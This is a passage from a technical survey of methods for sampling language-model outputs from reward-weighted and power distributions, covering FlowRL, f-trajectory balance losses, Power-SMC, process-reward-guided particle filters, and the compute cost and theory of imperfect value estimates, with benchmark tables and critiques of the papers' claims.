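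| Method | Math, 7B | Math, 32B | LiveCodeBench | Codeforces rating | HumanEval+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 23.0 | 22.7 | 30.7 | 887 | 80.9 |
| REINFORCE++ | 31.5 | 27.1 | 30.5 | 1208 | 76.6 |
| PPO | 32.0 | 43.3 | 35.1 | 1403 | 82.3 |
| GRPO | 32.5 | 38.3 | 32.8 | 1314 | 80.1 |
| FlowRL | 35.6 | 48.4 | 37.4 | 1549 | 83.3 |

GRPO is related to PPO and scores each answer against others for the same prompt. FlowRL has the best result in every column, but not on every benchmark. On the AMC 2023 competition problems, the 7B model scored 54.5% with FlowRL and 64.5% with GRPO. Most of FlowRL's gain in the averages came from MATH-500, Minerva and Olympiad problems.

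Removing the weight w lowered the 7B model's average from 35.6% to 26.7%, below all three baselines. Even with an off-policy loss, a slight mismatch between the model and its training texts can greatly reduce performance when training steps are limited.

### Does FlowRL still aim at its stated target?

Zhu and colleagues give the target as p0(s) × exp(β × r(s)), normalized. The weight w doesn't change this target, because multiplying a loss by a positive number doesn't change where it is zero. It changes only how much each answer counts during training.

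The length correction does change the optimum. Setting the loss to zero and solving for q gives

q(s) = p0(s) × exp(n × (β × r̂(s) − log Ẑ))

The reward and the normalizer now both count once per token, so a longer answer gains more probability if its scaled reward β × r̂ is above log Ẑ and loses more if it is below.

Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, with β = 1 and normalized rewards of 1 for correct answers and −1 for wrong ones.

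| Answer | Tokens | Base probability | Stated target | Optimum of the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, short | 2 | 25% | 44.0% | 38.7% |
| Correct, long | 4 | 25% | 44.0% | 59.9% |
| Wrong | 2 | 50% | 11.9% | 1.4% |

The two correct answers have the same reward and the same base probability, so the stated target assigns them equal probability. But the distribution that minimizes the loss gives the longer one more probability.

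The experiments use β = 15. Whenever a group contains both correct and wrong answers, their normalized rewards differ by at least 2, so the stated target already favors correct answers by a factor of at least e^30, about 10 trillion. It is therefore almost the same as the base model's distribution over correct answers. The length correction keeps this preference and adds one for longer solutions. If the base model solves a problem 25% of the time, and nearly all its correct solutions have about 1,000 tokens, the optimum makes a correct solution of that length about 4 times as likely as under the base model, one of 2,000 tokens about 16 times as likely, and one of 500 tokens about twice as likely.

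Normalizing rewards within a group causes a separate problem. A correct answer gets a reward of about 2.6 if it is the only correct one in a group of eight, and about 0.4 if seven of the eight are correct. The same answer's reward therefore varies between groups, and no fixed distribution can bring the loss to zero on all of them. Zhu and colleagues accurately describe the length correction as reward shaping. FlowRL is better understood as a successful training method inspired by trajectory balance than as a sampler for the paper's target distribution.

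The comparison with the baselines also changes several things at once, so the accuracy gains could come from the loss, the length correction, the very high reward strength or a combination of them. Zhu and colleagues call PPO and GRPO reward-maximizing methods, although the GRPO objective they write out includes a KL penalty.

FlowRL measured diversity by asking GPT-4o-mini to rate, from 1 to 5, each set of 16 answers to a problem from the 2024 and 2025 AIME, a high-school mathematics competition. A rating of 1 means that at least 14 answers use essentially the same approach, and 5 means that no approach appears more than three times. FlowRL's rating was nearly double that of PPO, the best baseline.

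The judge's instructions don't include checking whether an answer is correct. Even the 32B FlowRL model gets more than three quarters of its AIME answers wrong, so the rating mostly reflects the variety of failed attempts. A model can get a high rating by making many different mistakes, even though the target distribution gives those mistakes almost no probability. Zhu and colleagues did not measure how far the model's distribution is from the target.

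### Changing the loss changes the divergence

Trajectory balance squares the difference between two log probabilities. *f-Trajectory Balance* (Fawkes and Hartford, 2026) replaces the square with other functions. Let Δ(s) = log q(s) − log target(s), which is negative if the model produces the text s too rarely and positive if it does so too often. Any strictly convex function of Δ with its minimum at 0 gives a loss that is minimized when the model matches the target, provided the training texts cover everything the target can produce.

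The choice of function matters before training reaches that optimum. If the texts are the model's own drafts and ℓ is the loss function, the average gradient is

average over q of ℓ′(Δ(s)) × ∇ log q(s)

Many ways of comparing two distributions are f-divergences, which average f(q(s) / target(s)) over the target, where f is a convex function with f(1) = 0. The gradient of an f-divergence has the same form as the one above, with f′(q(s) / target(s)) in place of ℓ′(Δ(s)). The two gradients match when ℓ′(Δ) equals f′(e^Δ) up to a constant, whose contribution to the gradient averages to zero. Fawkes and Hartford prove that this correspondence between such losses and f-divergences is one-to-one.

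The earlier toy sampler that starts with x once in 1,000 drafts produces x1 too rarely by a factor of 444. The table gives the slope ℓ′ for x1 and for a text that a model produces ten times too often. A negative slope means training raises the text's probability.

| Divergence | Loss | Slope, 444 times too rare | Slope, 10 times too common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | Δ + e^(−Δ) − 1 | −443 | 0.9 |
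| Squared Hellinger | 2Δ + 4e^(−Δ/2) − 4 | −40 | 1.4 |
| Reverse KL | Δ²/2 | −6.1 | 2.3 |
| Pearson χ² | e^Δ − Δ − 1 | −1.0 | 9.0 |

The forward KL loss gives a large correction when the sampler writes a text too rarely, and the Pearson loss does so when the sampler writes a text too often. As before, the large correction for x1 requires a replay buffer that contains x1, because the sampler almost never writes that text itself.

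The batch estimate of log Z also depends on the loss. For the squared loss it is the mean log ratio, and for the forward KL loss it is the logarithm of the mean importance weight, as in importance sampling. With the batch x1, x1, x2 and y1 from the base model, the two estimates are 0.35 and 0.56, and the true log Z is 0.588.

### High reward with uneven sampling

Fawkes and Hartford first tested the losses on problems with a known answer. On a 128 × 128 grid with high rewards near the four corners, samplers trained with the forward KL or Hellinger loss found all four regions and fitted the distribution faster than one trained with ordinary trajectory balance. The sampler trained with the Pearson loss stayed in the first region it found.

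Fawkes and Hartford's most direct evidence that a model can reach high reward with poor coverage comes from images. They started from a diffusion model that draws handwritten digits and trained it to draw only even or only odd ones, using a classifier's confidence as the reward. The baseline was relative trajectory balance, a 2024 version of the trajectory-balance loss that uses the diffusion model's intermediate steps and doesn't need the probability of the finished image. The model trained with this loss reached high reward because nearly all its digits had the right parity. A correct sampler would draw the five even digits about equally often, but this one drew far too many 0s and 6s. Fawkes and Hartford suggest that it favored 0s because they look least like odd digits.

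Losses that were better at covering modes sampled the digits more evenly. Starting with a mode-covering loss and gradually changing to a mode-seeking one gave the best trade-off. Counting digits is a coarse comparison with the target, but it can reveal a missing mode. The result is for a small image model, so it doesn't show how often language models miss modes.

### Comparison with PPO under delay

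Fawkes and Hartford trained three Qwen 2.5 models and OLMo 2 7B on math problems, using answers from a copy of the model 50 training steps old. They report that standard GRPO can't be used with this delay, so they compared their balance losses with a PPO implementation that included several recent stabilizing changes. Over 300 steps and three runs per setting, PPO was unstable and its results varied between models. The balance losses trained stably without clipping or importance weights, which FlowRL had needed even with a much shorter delay.

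This is good evidence that the losses tolerate old data. The evidence on coverage is weaker, because the language-model experiments measured only reward and entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many tokens. The mode-covering losses gave higher entropy, and the difference also appeared on AIME problems and medical questions, although all the models scored very poorly on both.

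The losses in these experiments also differed slightly from those in the table. The reward strength was 1,000, which would make the exponentials overflow, so Fawkes and Hartford divide Δ by the reward strength before applying the loss. This leaves the optimum unchanged but shrinks the differences between the losses. For a text that is 444 times too rare, the slope becomes −0.006 for both the forward KL and reverse KL versions, so the large correction for missing texts disappears.

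With right-or-wrong rewards, what remains is mostly a difference in emphasis between prompts. Their formulas, applied to a group of 16 answers while the model is still close to its starting point, give these slopes:

| Group | Forward KL version | Pearson version |
|---|---|---|
| 1 correct, slope for the correct answer | −1.45 | −0.62 |
| 15 correct, slope for the wrong answer | 0.62 | 1.45 |

The forward KL version puts more weight on difficult prompts, while the Pearson version puts more on prompts the model has nearly mastered. Either could affect entropy without preserving more kinds of correct answer.

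Fawkes and Hartford also point out that Moonshot AI used a closely related loss to train its large Kimi K1.5 and K2 models. It replaces log Ẑ in the squared loss with the average reward, and p0 with the model that generated the answers. Because that model keeps changing, the target does too. If each round reached its optimum, ten rounds would produce the original base model reweighted at ten times the reward strength.

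### Diffusion language models and prompts

A diffusion language model can reach the same text through many sequences of steps. In *Beyond Mode-Seeking RL*, Ahmadi, Parthasarathi and Cui (2026) argue that RL on the final reward reinforces whichever sequences come up early, which narrows the range of solutions. Their method, TraFL, uses trajectory balance with a learned log Ẑ. Diffusion models don't provide exact probabilities for whole texts, so TraFL hides random tokens in a finished answer and uses the average log probability of restoring them instead. Like FlowRL, TraFL compares a per-token average with a reward for the whole answer, so the optimum may again depend on length.

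Of the three methods used to post-train LLaDA-8B-Instruct (TraFL, ESPO and JustGRPO), only TraFL improved on the base model in every combination of benchmark and answer length. Ahmadi and colleagues also used a language model to judge whether the correct answers showed a wider range of strategies. This judgment is a proxy for coverage and does not measure distance to the target distribution.

The same loss can train a model to write prompts for another model. In the red-teaming task above, for example, a toxicity classifier supplies the reward. A prompt optimizer would instead use the other model's score on a task as the reward.

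## Particle methods for reasoning without retraining

Particle methods can also improve a model's reasoning without changing its weights, if there is a way to judge which partial solutions are worth continuing. That judgment can be based on the model's own probabilities or on a separate process reward model, which scores a solution step by step.

### The power distribution

The power distribution raises the base model's probability of a whole text to an exponent α above 1 and rescales the result:

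target(s) = p0(s)^α / Z = p0(s) × exp((α − 1) × log p0(s)) / Z

This is a reward-weighted target with reward log p0(s) and reward strength β = α − 1. The experiments below usually use α = 4, which gives β = 3. Hu and colleagues trained a GFlowNet on a target of this kind for single sentences.

The potential, p0(s)^(α − 1), never exceeds 1, so rejection sampling would be exact, but it would be far too slow to use. If a solution has 300 tokens with probability 0.9 each, rejection sampling at α = 4 would keep it about once in 10^41 drafts.

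This reward does not directly measure correctness. Karan and Du proposed sampling from this distribution for reasoning in 2025. They argue that reinforcement learning mostly concentrates a model on solutions it already found likely, so sampling could give similar gains without training. The method helps only if a model's likely solutions tend to be its correct ones. It also favors short texts, because each extra token multiplies the probability by a number no greater than 1.

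### Why a lower temperature doesn't sample it

Sampling each token at temperature 1/α raises the next-token probabilities to the power α and rescales them at every token, whereas the power distribution rescales only once, over complete texts.

Suppose a text starts with A (probability 0.6) or B (0.4). After A there are ten equally likely endings, and after B there is only one. Sampling at temperature 1/4 picks A as the first token with probability 0.6^4 / (0.6^4 + 0.4^4) = 83.5%, so it produces the B text 16.5% of the time. The power distribution weights each whole text by the fourth power of its probability. The B text has weight 0.4^4 = 0.0256, while the ten A texts have a combined weight of 10 × 0.06^4, or about 0.00013. The B text therefore has 99.5% of the probability.

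### Metropolis–Hastings sampling

Karan and Du use the Metropolis–Hastings rule described earlier to target the power distribution, which is proportional to p0(s)^α. Their sampler writes a block of tokens, then repeatedly picks a position in the text, regenerates everything after it, and accepts or rejects the new version. With enough moves, the resulting samples follow the power distribution.

The moves have to run one after another. Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Power-SMC* that a 2,048-token answer, with blocks of 64 tokens and ten moves per block, takes about 83 times as many token steps as ordinary generation. Even if every move changed only the latest block, it would take about six times as many.

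### Power-SMC

Power-SMC runs 64 particles in parallel. Each particle draws its next token at temperature 1/α, and its weight is multiplied by

sum over next tokens v of p0(v | text so far)^α

This factor is the normalizer that low-temperature sampling divides by, so multiplying by it reverses the division, much as the weight for a token mask does. At α = 4 the factor is 1 if the model is certain of the next token and 1/8 if it splits its probability evenly between two tokens. Particles that pass through many uncertain points lose weight. In the A/B example, the second factor is 10 × 0.1^4 = 0.001 after A and 1 after B, so B's share approaches the correct value as the number of particles grows.

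As with the twist-induced proposal, the weight doesn't depend on which token the particle draws. Azizi and colleagues prove that no other proposal based only on the text so far has this property. The weights still differ between particles, and some of that difference is misleading because the intermediate target p0(text so far)^α ignores how the text might continue. After the first token in the example, this target still favors A.

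Every 64 tokens, the sampler resamples if the effective sample size is below half the number of particles. It also raises the exponent gradually from 1 to 4 over the first 100 tokens, so that a few particles don't get most of the weight at the start. Each time the exponent increases, the sampler multiplies each weight by p0(text so far) raised to the amount of the increase, which leaves the final target the same. At the end it draws one text in proportion to weight.

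### Accuracy and waiting time

The table shows accuracy in percent for Qwen2.5-7B, and the last column gives the time on MATH500 relative to ordinary sampling. MATH500 contains 500 competition problems, GPQA contains graduate-level science questions, and HumanEval tests short Python functions. Best-of-64 draws 64 answers and keeps the one with the highest base-model probability. Scalable Power Sampling, by Ji and colleagues, estimates the effect of future tokens by sampling continuations.

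| Method | MATH500 | GSM8K | GPQA | HumanEval | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 49.8 | 60.7 | 21.7 | 64.0 | 1.0 |
| Temperature 1/4 | 62.8 | 77.0 | 29.3 | 72.0 | 1.2 |
| Best-of-64 | 67.0 | – | 30.3 | 65.9 | – |
| Metropolis–Hastings | 70.6 | 84.5 | 31.8 | 76.2 | 28.3 |
| Scalable Power Sampling | 70.8 | 82.5 | 32.8 | 75.6 | 2.5–3.5 |
| Power-SMC | 71.5 | 84.8 | 33.3 | 78.1 | 1.6 |
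| GRPO (trained) | 74.0 | – | 35.4 | 56.1 | – |

Power-SMC was the most accurate untrained method in 13 of 16 pairings of four models with four benchmarks. The reported speed-up of up to 17.6 times over Metropolis–Hastings matches the MATH500 column here (28.3 against 1.6). In the paper's full timings, the speed-up ranges from about 5 to 40 times.

These figures measure waiting time, not computation. Power-SMC still runs 64 particles, so it uses about as many token steps in total as Metropolis–Hastings. It finishes sooner because it runs the particles in parallel, using GPU capacity that would be idle if the GPU generated one text at a time. A server busy with other users would have less idle capacity.

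In experiments with Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH500, ordinary sampling scored 49.6%, and lowering the temperature to 1/4 was enough to reach 69.0%. Weighting 64 particles without resampling gave 72.6%, and adding resampling gave 76.2%, compared with 71.4% for best-of-64. Resampling therefore added 3.6 points, or 18 of the 500 problems, at the same particle count. Nearly three quarters of the total gain over ordinary sampling came from lowering the temperature, which takes almost no extra compute.

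### How close the samples are to the power distribution

Power-SMC is designed to sample its target, but Azizi and colleagues did not measure how close it gets. Their tuning experiments suggest that 64 particles are not enough. An exact sampler would have the same accuracy however quickly the exponent rose, because the final target doesn't change. But accuracy was 74.0% with no gradual rise, 76.2% with a rise over 100 tokens and 75.4% with a rise over 400.

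Azizi and colleagues use pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k independent samples is correct, as evidence of diversity. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH500, Power-SMC and Metropolis–Hastings both reached about 98% at k = 16, while the model trained with GRPO leveled off near 90%. They take the matching curves as confirmation that the two samplers have the same target distribution and similar diversity.

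Pass@k can't establish this, because sampling error can also produce variety. In the A/B example with four particles, 49% of runs contain no B text and must return an A text, although exact samples would start with A only 0.5% of the time, so the sampler would look more diverse than the target. The comparison also uses unequal compute, since 16 samples from Power-SMC use 1,024 particles, while 16 samples from the GRPO model use 16 drafts.

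Sharpening can also harm models that have learned to reason at length. On HumanEval, Qwen3-4B scored 46.8% with ordinary sampling and 40.8% at temperature 1/4. Azizi and colleagues observe that strong sharpening from the first token tends to make the model finish its reasoning early. Power-SMC, which increases the sharpening gradually, scored 50.6%.

### Drafting with a smaller model

The proposal can also come from a smaller model. In ordinary speculative decoding, a small draft model writes several tokens, the large model checks them in one pass, and the system discards everything after the first rejected token. The output follows the large model's distribution exactly, but the speed depends on how often the large model accepts the draft tokens.

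In *Faster LLM Inference via Sequential Monte Carlo*, Emara, Barba da Costa and colleagues (2026) weight particles instead of rejecting draft tokens. The draft model q extends each particle by K tokens, and each token multiplies the particle's weight by p0 / q. The large model then adds one token, and resampling works as usual. Every round adds K + 1 tokens, but the output only approximates the large model's distribution. Their error bound shrinks as the number of particles grows, but it covers only one round.

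For the power distribution, the weight for a drafted token becomes p0^α / q, which magnifies disagreements between the models. Suppose the draft model gives two tokens probability 0.25 each, while the large model gives them 0.5 and 0.1. For ordinary sampling, the weights are 2 and 0.4, a ratio of 5. At α = 4, they are 0.25 and 0.0004, a ratio of 625. A draft model that is adequate for ordinary sampling may therefore need many more particles for the power distribution.

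Emara and colleagues tested power sampling on MATH500, using a 1-billion-parameter Llama model to draft for an 8-billion-parameter one. Accuracy was 10% higher than the large model's, and pass@k was at least as high for every larger k. The experiment was small and did not compare the method with Power-SMC or with best-of-N with the same compute. Their headline speed-ups, 2.36 times over speculative decoding and 5.2 times over ordinary generation, are for sampling from a 70-billion-parameter model's own distribution, not for power sampling.

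### Scoring steps with a process reward model

A process reward model estimates from a partial solution whether the final answer will be correct. In 2024, Feng and colleagues applied twisted SMC to step-by-step mathematics. In 2025, Puri and colleagues used a simpler particle filter. The base model writes each step, the process reward model scores it, and the sampler resamples the partial solutions in proportion to the scores.

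Giannone, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Premature Exploitation in Particle-based Monte Carlo for Inference-Time Scaling*, found that this filter often commits too early. They sampled completions of 1,000-token partial solutions to 128 MATH500 problems to estimate how often each partial solution led to a correct answer. The reward model's scores were consistently too high. Its early scores also varied too much between particles, which soon led to the particle impoverishment described earlier.

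The target adds to the problem by multiplying the base model's probability by the score at every step, which counts the same evidence repeatedly. Suppose a perfect reward model gives one partial solution a success probability of 0.8 and another 0.4, and both stay the same for ten steps. The first should have twice the weight of the second, but multiplying the scores gives it 2^10 = 1,024 times the weight. A twist function avoids this because each step's weight is the new estimate divided by the old one.

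### Delaying the commitment

Giannone and colleagues' remedy, entropic particle filtering, flattens the resampling probabilities when the weights become uneven. It divides the scores by a temperature before exponentiating them:

temperature = (N / effective sample size) × (1 − step / maximum steps)

The method tempers the resampling weights only in the first half of the steps and only when the effective sample size is at most half the number of particles, so the temperature is never below 1. With 16 particles and an effective sample size of 4 at the start, the temperature is 4, so a particle with 16 times the weight of another is only twice as likely to be copied. An optional look-ahead samples one more step for each particle, multiplies the particle's weight by that step's score, and then discards the step.

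The tests used 2 to 32 particles and a 7-billion-parameter process reward model. The table gives accuracy on the AIME, averaged over five particle counts and five runs.

| Model and exam | Best-of-N | Particle filter | Entropic filter | Entropic filter with look-ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, 2024 | 20.2 | 21.6 | 21.0 | – |
| Qwen2.5-7B, 2025 | 15.8 | 19.8 | 25.1 | – |
| Qwen3-1.7B, 2024 | 18.8 | 20.4 | 25.0 | 25.6 |
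| Qwen3-1.7B, 2025 | 18.4 | 18.6 | 20.8 | 23.0 |

Each exam has 30 problems, so a five-point difference is one or two problems. The MATH500 tests used only 128 problems. With Qwen2.5-1.5B, the entropic filter solved eight more of them than the plain filter did, and with Qwen2.5-7B it solved one more.

In Giannone and colleagues' AIME results, the entropic filter's advantage over the plain one is larger with many particles than with few, although they say the opposite. They report one average weighted toward large particle counts and another weighted toward small counts. In all eight combinations of model and exam, the advantage is larger in the average weighted toward large counts. In four of them, the entropic filter is slightly worse than the plain one in the average weighted toward small counts.

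Methods with the same number of particles can use different amounts of computation, since the entropic filter tends to produce longer answers and the look-ahead version generates an extra step per particle. In a comparison that accounted for this extra computation, the look-ahead version matched the entropic filter on the 2024 exam with a quarter to a half as many particles.

The longest runs gave the largest gain. With up to 12,000 tokens per answer and reasoning mode off, Qwen3-1.7B scored 38.9% on the 2025 exam with the entropic filter, compared with 26.6% for the plain filter and 28.8% for best-of-N. With reasoning mode on, the same model scored 35.5% alone and 41.1% with best-of-N, so the search recovered most of the accuracy lost by turning reasoning mode off.

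All the guided methods return the answer that the process reward model scores highest. Giannone and colleagues describe the procedure as posterior inference but use it to search for one good answer. Flattening the resampling probabilities is a sensible way to widen that search, even though it changes the distribution.

### Adding look-ahead and Markov chain moves

Markovic-Voronov and colleagues combine the two sources of guidance. Their method samples tokens at temperature 1/4, weights particles by a reward, and applies the Markov chain moves described earlier. To decide whether to accept a move, it samples two continuations from each of the old and new versions and compares their estimated future value.

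They used 16 particles and three 7-billion-parameter models. A process reward model guided the mathematics and science tasks. For HumanEval, the reward came from running unit tests, with a smaller reward for valid syntax, and the particles could resample every 64 tokens. These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B, in percent:

| Method | MATH500 | GPQA | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 49.8 | 27.8 | 32.9 |
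| Best-of-N | 65.0 | 28.2 | 60.9 |
| Power-SMC | 71.6 | 31.3 | 68.3 |
| SMC with reward only | 71.0 | 32.3 | 78.7 |
| Full method | 79.0 | 38.4 | 87.8 |
| GRPO (trained) | 74.0 | 35.4 | 56.1 |

The abstract gives 78.4% for MATH500 instead of 79.0%. The discrepancy is larger on HumanEval, where Azizi and colleagues report 64.0% for ordinary sampling from the same model and 78.1% for Power-SMC. Differences this large make comparisons between the papers unreliable.

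Adding the look-ahead and the moves to reward-only SMC raised MATH500 scores by 8.0 points for Qwen2.5-7B, 2.6 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B and 8.8 for DeepSeek-Math-7B. Both versions used 16 particles, but the full method generates many more tokens. Markovic-Voronov and colleagues' only comparison by token count used 82 HumanEval problems. On these, best-of-N and reward-only SMC stopped improving at 73%, while the full method reached 94% with about 144,000 tokens per problem.

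That comparison favors the full method, because best-of-N chose its answers by the base model's probability rather than by the unit tests. The obvious baseline is to draw many programs and keep one that passes the tests, which would use the same information as the full method. If the tests that guided the sampler were also used for grading, the score would mainly measure how well the sampler searches when it has access to the grading tests.

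This method is also a search, because its weights and its moves target different distributions. Its accuracy can therefore show that it finds good answers, but not that it samples them in the right proportions.

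## Compute cost and the effect of errors in the value estimate

Most of the text that a particle method generates never reaches the user. How much it has to generate depends on how far the proposal is from the target and, once resampling starts, on how well the twist function from the earlier sections scores unfinished text. Papers on errors in the twist function usually call a learned twist a value estimate, written V̂, and the optimal twist the true value.

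### How the sample size grows

Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015) proved in *The sample size required in importance sampling* that importance sampling needs about exp(KL(target, proposal)) draws. The estimate is usually inaccurate with far fewer draws and usually accurate with far more.

The number of draws needed can be many times exp(KL). *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (2026) restates the theorem's exact bounds. With exp(KL + t) draws, the average relative error in the estimate of Z is at most e^(−t/4) plus a term that depends on how often a text drawn from the target has a log ratio, log(target/proposal), more than t/2 above its mean. Reducing e^(−t/4) to 10% takes 10,000 times exp(KL) draws. For a rare yes/no constraint with the base model as the proposal, the extra term is zero, and about 100 times exp(KL) draws are enough for a relative standard deviation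 of 10%.

When the weights vary a lot, the extra term dominates. *Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling* (2020) instead bounds the error with the chi-square divergence, which is the variance of w/Z over draws from the proposal. Adding 1 to this divergence gives the number of draws per effective sample, which is the inverse of the effective fraction computed earlier.

The table shows both measures for the two-token example and for the text made of ten independent copies of it, with the base model as the proposal.

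| Reward strength β | Effective samples per draw, one copy | exp(KL), ten copies | Draws per effective sample, ten copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.86 | 2 | 4.7 |
| 1 | 0.51 | 29 | 900 |
| 2 | 0.17 | 305,000 | 56 million |

Doubling β from 1 to 2 turns the potentials 4 and 8 into 16 and 64, which cuts the effective sample size from 51% to 17% of the draws. With ten copies, the same change multiplies the required draws by about 60,000. The two measures for ten copies differ widely because the KL divergence averages the log ratios and ignores their spread. I would treat exp(KL) as a rough minimum.

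Resampling can avoid this growth when each copy's potential is available as soon as the copy is complete, as the earlier calculation with 1,000 particles showed. If the reward is available only at the end, the sampler needs value estimates to get the same benefit.

### Counting the cost of a run

To illustrate where the compute goes, suppose SMC runs 32 particles on a 1,000-token answer, with a check every 50 tokens.

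Generating the particles takes 32,000 tokens instead of 1,000. A process reward model that scores every particle at every check is called 640 times, compared with 32 if it scored only finished answers. These calls can take more compute than generating the tokens. In Golowich and colleagues' math experiments, the reward model had 7 billion parameters and the base model about 1 billion, so even if the reward model read only the new tokens at each check, it would do about seven times as much arithmetic as the base model did to generate them.

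Estimating values by sampling takes even more compute. If the sampler completes each particle four times at every check, the completions add about 1.2 million tokens, 38 times the number generated for the particles. This is why the look-ahead methods in the previous section sample only a step or a few short continuations.

Token counts leave out waiting time and memory use. No particle can pass a check until all of them have reached it, so if a block is a sentence or a line of code, the whole group waits for the longest one. Duplicating a particle also duplicates its cache of internal vectors. At 130 kilobytes per token, which is typical of an 8-billion-parameter model, 32 separate caches for 1,000-token answers take about 4 gigabytes. Storing shared openings once, as LLaMPPL does, saves most of this memory when the particles have recent common ancestors, which is also when they are least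 diverse.

*On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling* (Zhu and Lu, 2026) uses the number of particles times the number of steps as its baseline cost, then adds the cost of the proposal and the weights. This count leaves out waiting and cache copying, so it is a better measure of total work than of response time.

### When training pays for itself

Suppose training a model to sample the target costs as much as C ordinary generations. The trained model then uses one generation per answer, and a particle method uses N. After m answers, the totals are C + m and N × m, which are equal when

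m = C / (N − 1)

With the illustrative values C = 3.1 million and N = 32, training pays for itself after 100,000 answers.

Small changes in the assumptions can change the break-even point a lot. If scoring each particle takes half as much compute as a generation, a particle answer takes as much compute as 48 generations, and the break-even point falls to about 66,000 answers. If the user wants eight answers to the same prompt and accepts eight particles from one run, each answer takes the compute of only four generations, and the break-even point rises to about a million. Those eight particles may share most of their text, though, so they can be less useful than eight independent answers.

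C also covers training for only one target. A new reward model or reward strength requires training again, unless the network takes the condition as an input. Training for a constraint used in a single request never reaches the break-even point, whereas training for a fixed safety classifier on a busy service could reach it within hours. The formula also assumes that both methods are equally accurate, which the comparisons in earlier sections mostly don't establish.

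### How many particles an imperfect estimate needs

Zhu and Lu study how the number of particles depends on the quality of V̂. They make two assumptions about it, both of which must hold for every partial text:

- One step changes V̂ by at most a factor of L, up or down.
- V̂ is within a factor of 1 + ε of its own average one step later, where the average is over the base model's next steps.

They call ε the Bellman error, which is zero for the optimal twist. A step can be a token or a whole sentence.

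If the base model is the proposal, the following number of particles is enough to bring the output within total variation distance δ of the target after T steps:

N = L^6 × T × (1 + ε)^(6(T − 1)) / (2δ)

With T = 20, L = 2 and δ = 0.1, this gives 6,400 particles for a perfect estimate, 1.7 million for ε = 0.05 and 6.8 trillion for ε = 0.2. These numbers are sufficient, but SMC may need far fewer, so the formula is a poor way to choose a particle count. It is more useful for showing how compute scales. If ε is at most 1/T, the exponential factor stays below e^6, or about 400, for any text length, and the total work grows only as T²/δ. Staying within this bound when the text doubles in length requires halving the error per step.

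Zhu and Lu also prove a lower bound for any method that can only draw next steps from the base model and query V̂. In the worst case, the work needed to get within a distance of 1/3 of the target grows as (1 + ε)^(2T/3), or as L^(2T/3) if only the first assumption holds. The proof uses a target with more than half of its probability on texts that a sampler can find only by trying one path after another. Without constant factors, the lower bound for T = 20 and ε = 0.2 is about 11, compared with trillions for the upper bound, so the bounds leave the compute needed for a given value estimate very uncertain.

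### A condition that holds on average

Learned value estimates are unlikely to be accurate on every possible partial text. Golowich and colleagues require only that V̂ is accurate on average over the target. They prove that the total variation error of SMC after H steps is at most

H × √(A × (D + 1) / N)

Here A is the largest factor by which the target raises the probability of any next step compared with the base model. D bounds the chi-square divergence between the correct intermediate targets (p0 times the true value) and the ones the sampler uses (p0 times V̂).

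In the toy case, the target starts with y 55.6% of the time and the base model 20%, so A = 2.78. The earlier network gave y a value of 3 instead of 5. Its divergence D is the average of V̂ / (true value) multiplied by the average of (true value) / V̂, minus 1, with both averages over the target, which gives 0.778 × 1.370 − 1 = 0.066. A 40% error on more than half of the target's openings therefore barely changes the bound. The bound is still loose, since it requires about 1,200 particles to sample a two-token text with a sampling error of 0.1.

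The chi-square divergence can be enormous because of a few partial texts whose value V̂ badly underestimates. Golowich and colleagues therefore prove another version, with an error of at most

H × √(M × A / N) + (sum over steps of the target's probability of openings that V̂ makes at least M times too rare)

Adding particles shrinks only the first term. If V̂ gives almost no weight to 5% of the target at some step, this bound never falls below 0.05 for a moderate M. This formalizes Zhao and colleagues' concern that an opening whose twist is far too low is hard to recover.

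Golowich and colleagues tested whether these quantities predict errors in a real model, using the prompt-switching task described earlier with 32 particles. In one experiment, the base and target prompts were the same request for a short story, and V̂ initially favored a different style, such as a news article. Sampling error was larger when V̂ distorted the intermediate targets more. In the other experiment, V̂ was exact and the target prompt varied. Sampling error rose with the KL divergence between the target and the base model.

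The theory predicts much less for mathematics. On MATH500, Golowich and colleagues ran SMC and best-of-N 100 times per problem with 32 particles or drafts, and SMC was at least as accurate on the vast majority of problems. But less accurate intermediate targets often gave more correct answers. They also report that the chi-square divergences in their prompt-switching experiments were much larger than the number of particles, so the theorem gave no guarantee in the cases where SMC worked. They suggest that a theory of problem solving should be about whether the sampler reaches some of the correct answers, without requiring it to sample them in the right proportions.

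### Two improvements to SMC and one limit

SMC samples are biased because every run returns a text, even when the run's estimate Ẑ of Z is low. The earlier proof showed that Ẑ times each text's share of the weight is unbiased. Golowich and colleagues therefore accept each run with probability proportional to Ẑ and otherwise start again. With one particle this is ordinary rejection sampling, and with more particles Ẑ varies less, so fewer runs are rejected. If V̂ is always within a constant factor of the true value, the error shrinks exponentially with the extra computation, whereas the error bound for standard SMC shrinks only as 1/√N.

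Their other change fixes a weakness that remains even when V̂ is perfect. If the base model is the proposal, SMC can need a number of particles that grows at least as fast as √H. As in the toy case, all the particles can miss the better opening, and SMC then has to continue without it. The modified method picks a random existing particle, extends it with the base model, and accepts the result with probability V̂(new text) / (η × V̂(old text)), repeating until it has N acceptances. The constant η must be large enough to keep this probability at or below 1.

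With perfect estimates in the toy case, η is 2.78. The sampler always accepts y and accepts x 20% of the time. Accepted y's make up 0.2 of all draws and accepted x's make up 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, so y gets its correct share of 55.6%, even with a single particle. Each acceptance takes 2.78 draws on average. The error bound for this method depends only on the errors in V̂ and is zero when there are none.

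Golowich and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the number of particles needed by any particle filter that chooses its particles at each step without using scores from later steps. Even if V̂ is always within a factor of e³ (about 20) of the true value, no such filter can work with log H / (4 log log H) particles or fewer when H is large enough. For H = 10,000 this bound is about one particle, so it hardly restricts practical samplers. But it shows that the number of particles must grow with text length unless the sampler can look ahead or go back.

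### How small errors compound

The problem is easiest to see in a sampler with one particle, which draws each token in proportion to p0 × V̂ with no later correction. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the base model writes the letters a, b and c with equal probability and the constraint forbids c. Under the target distribution, a and b each have probability 1/2 at every position.

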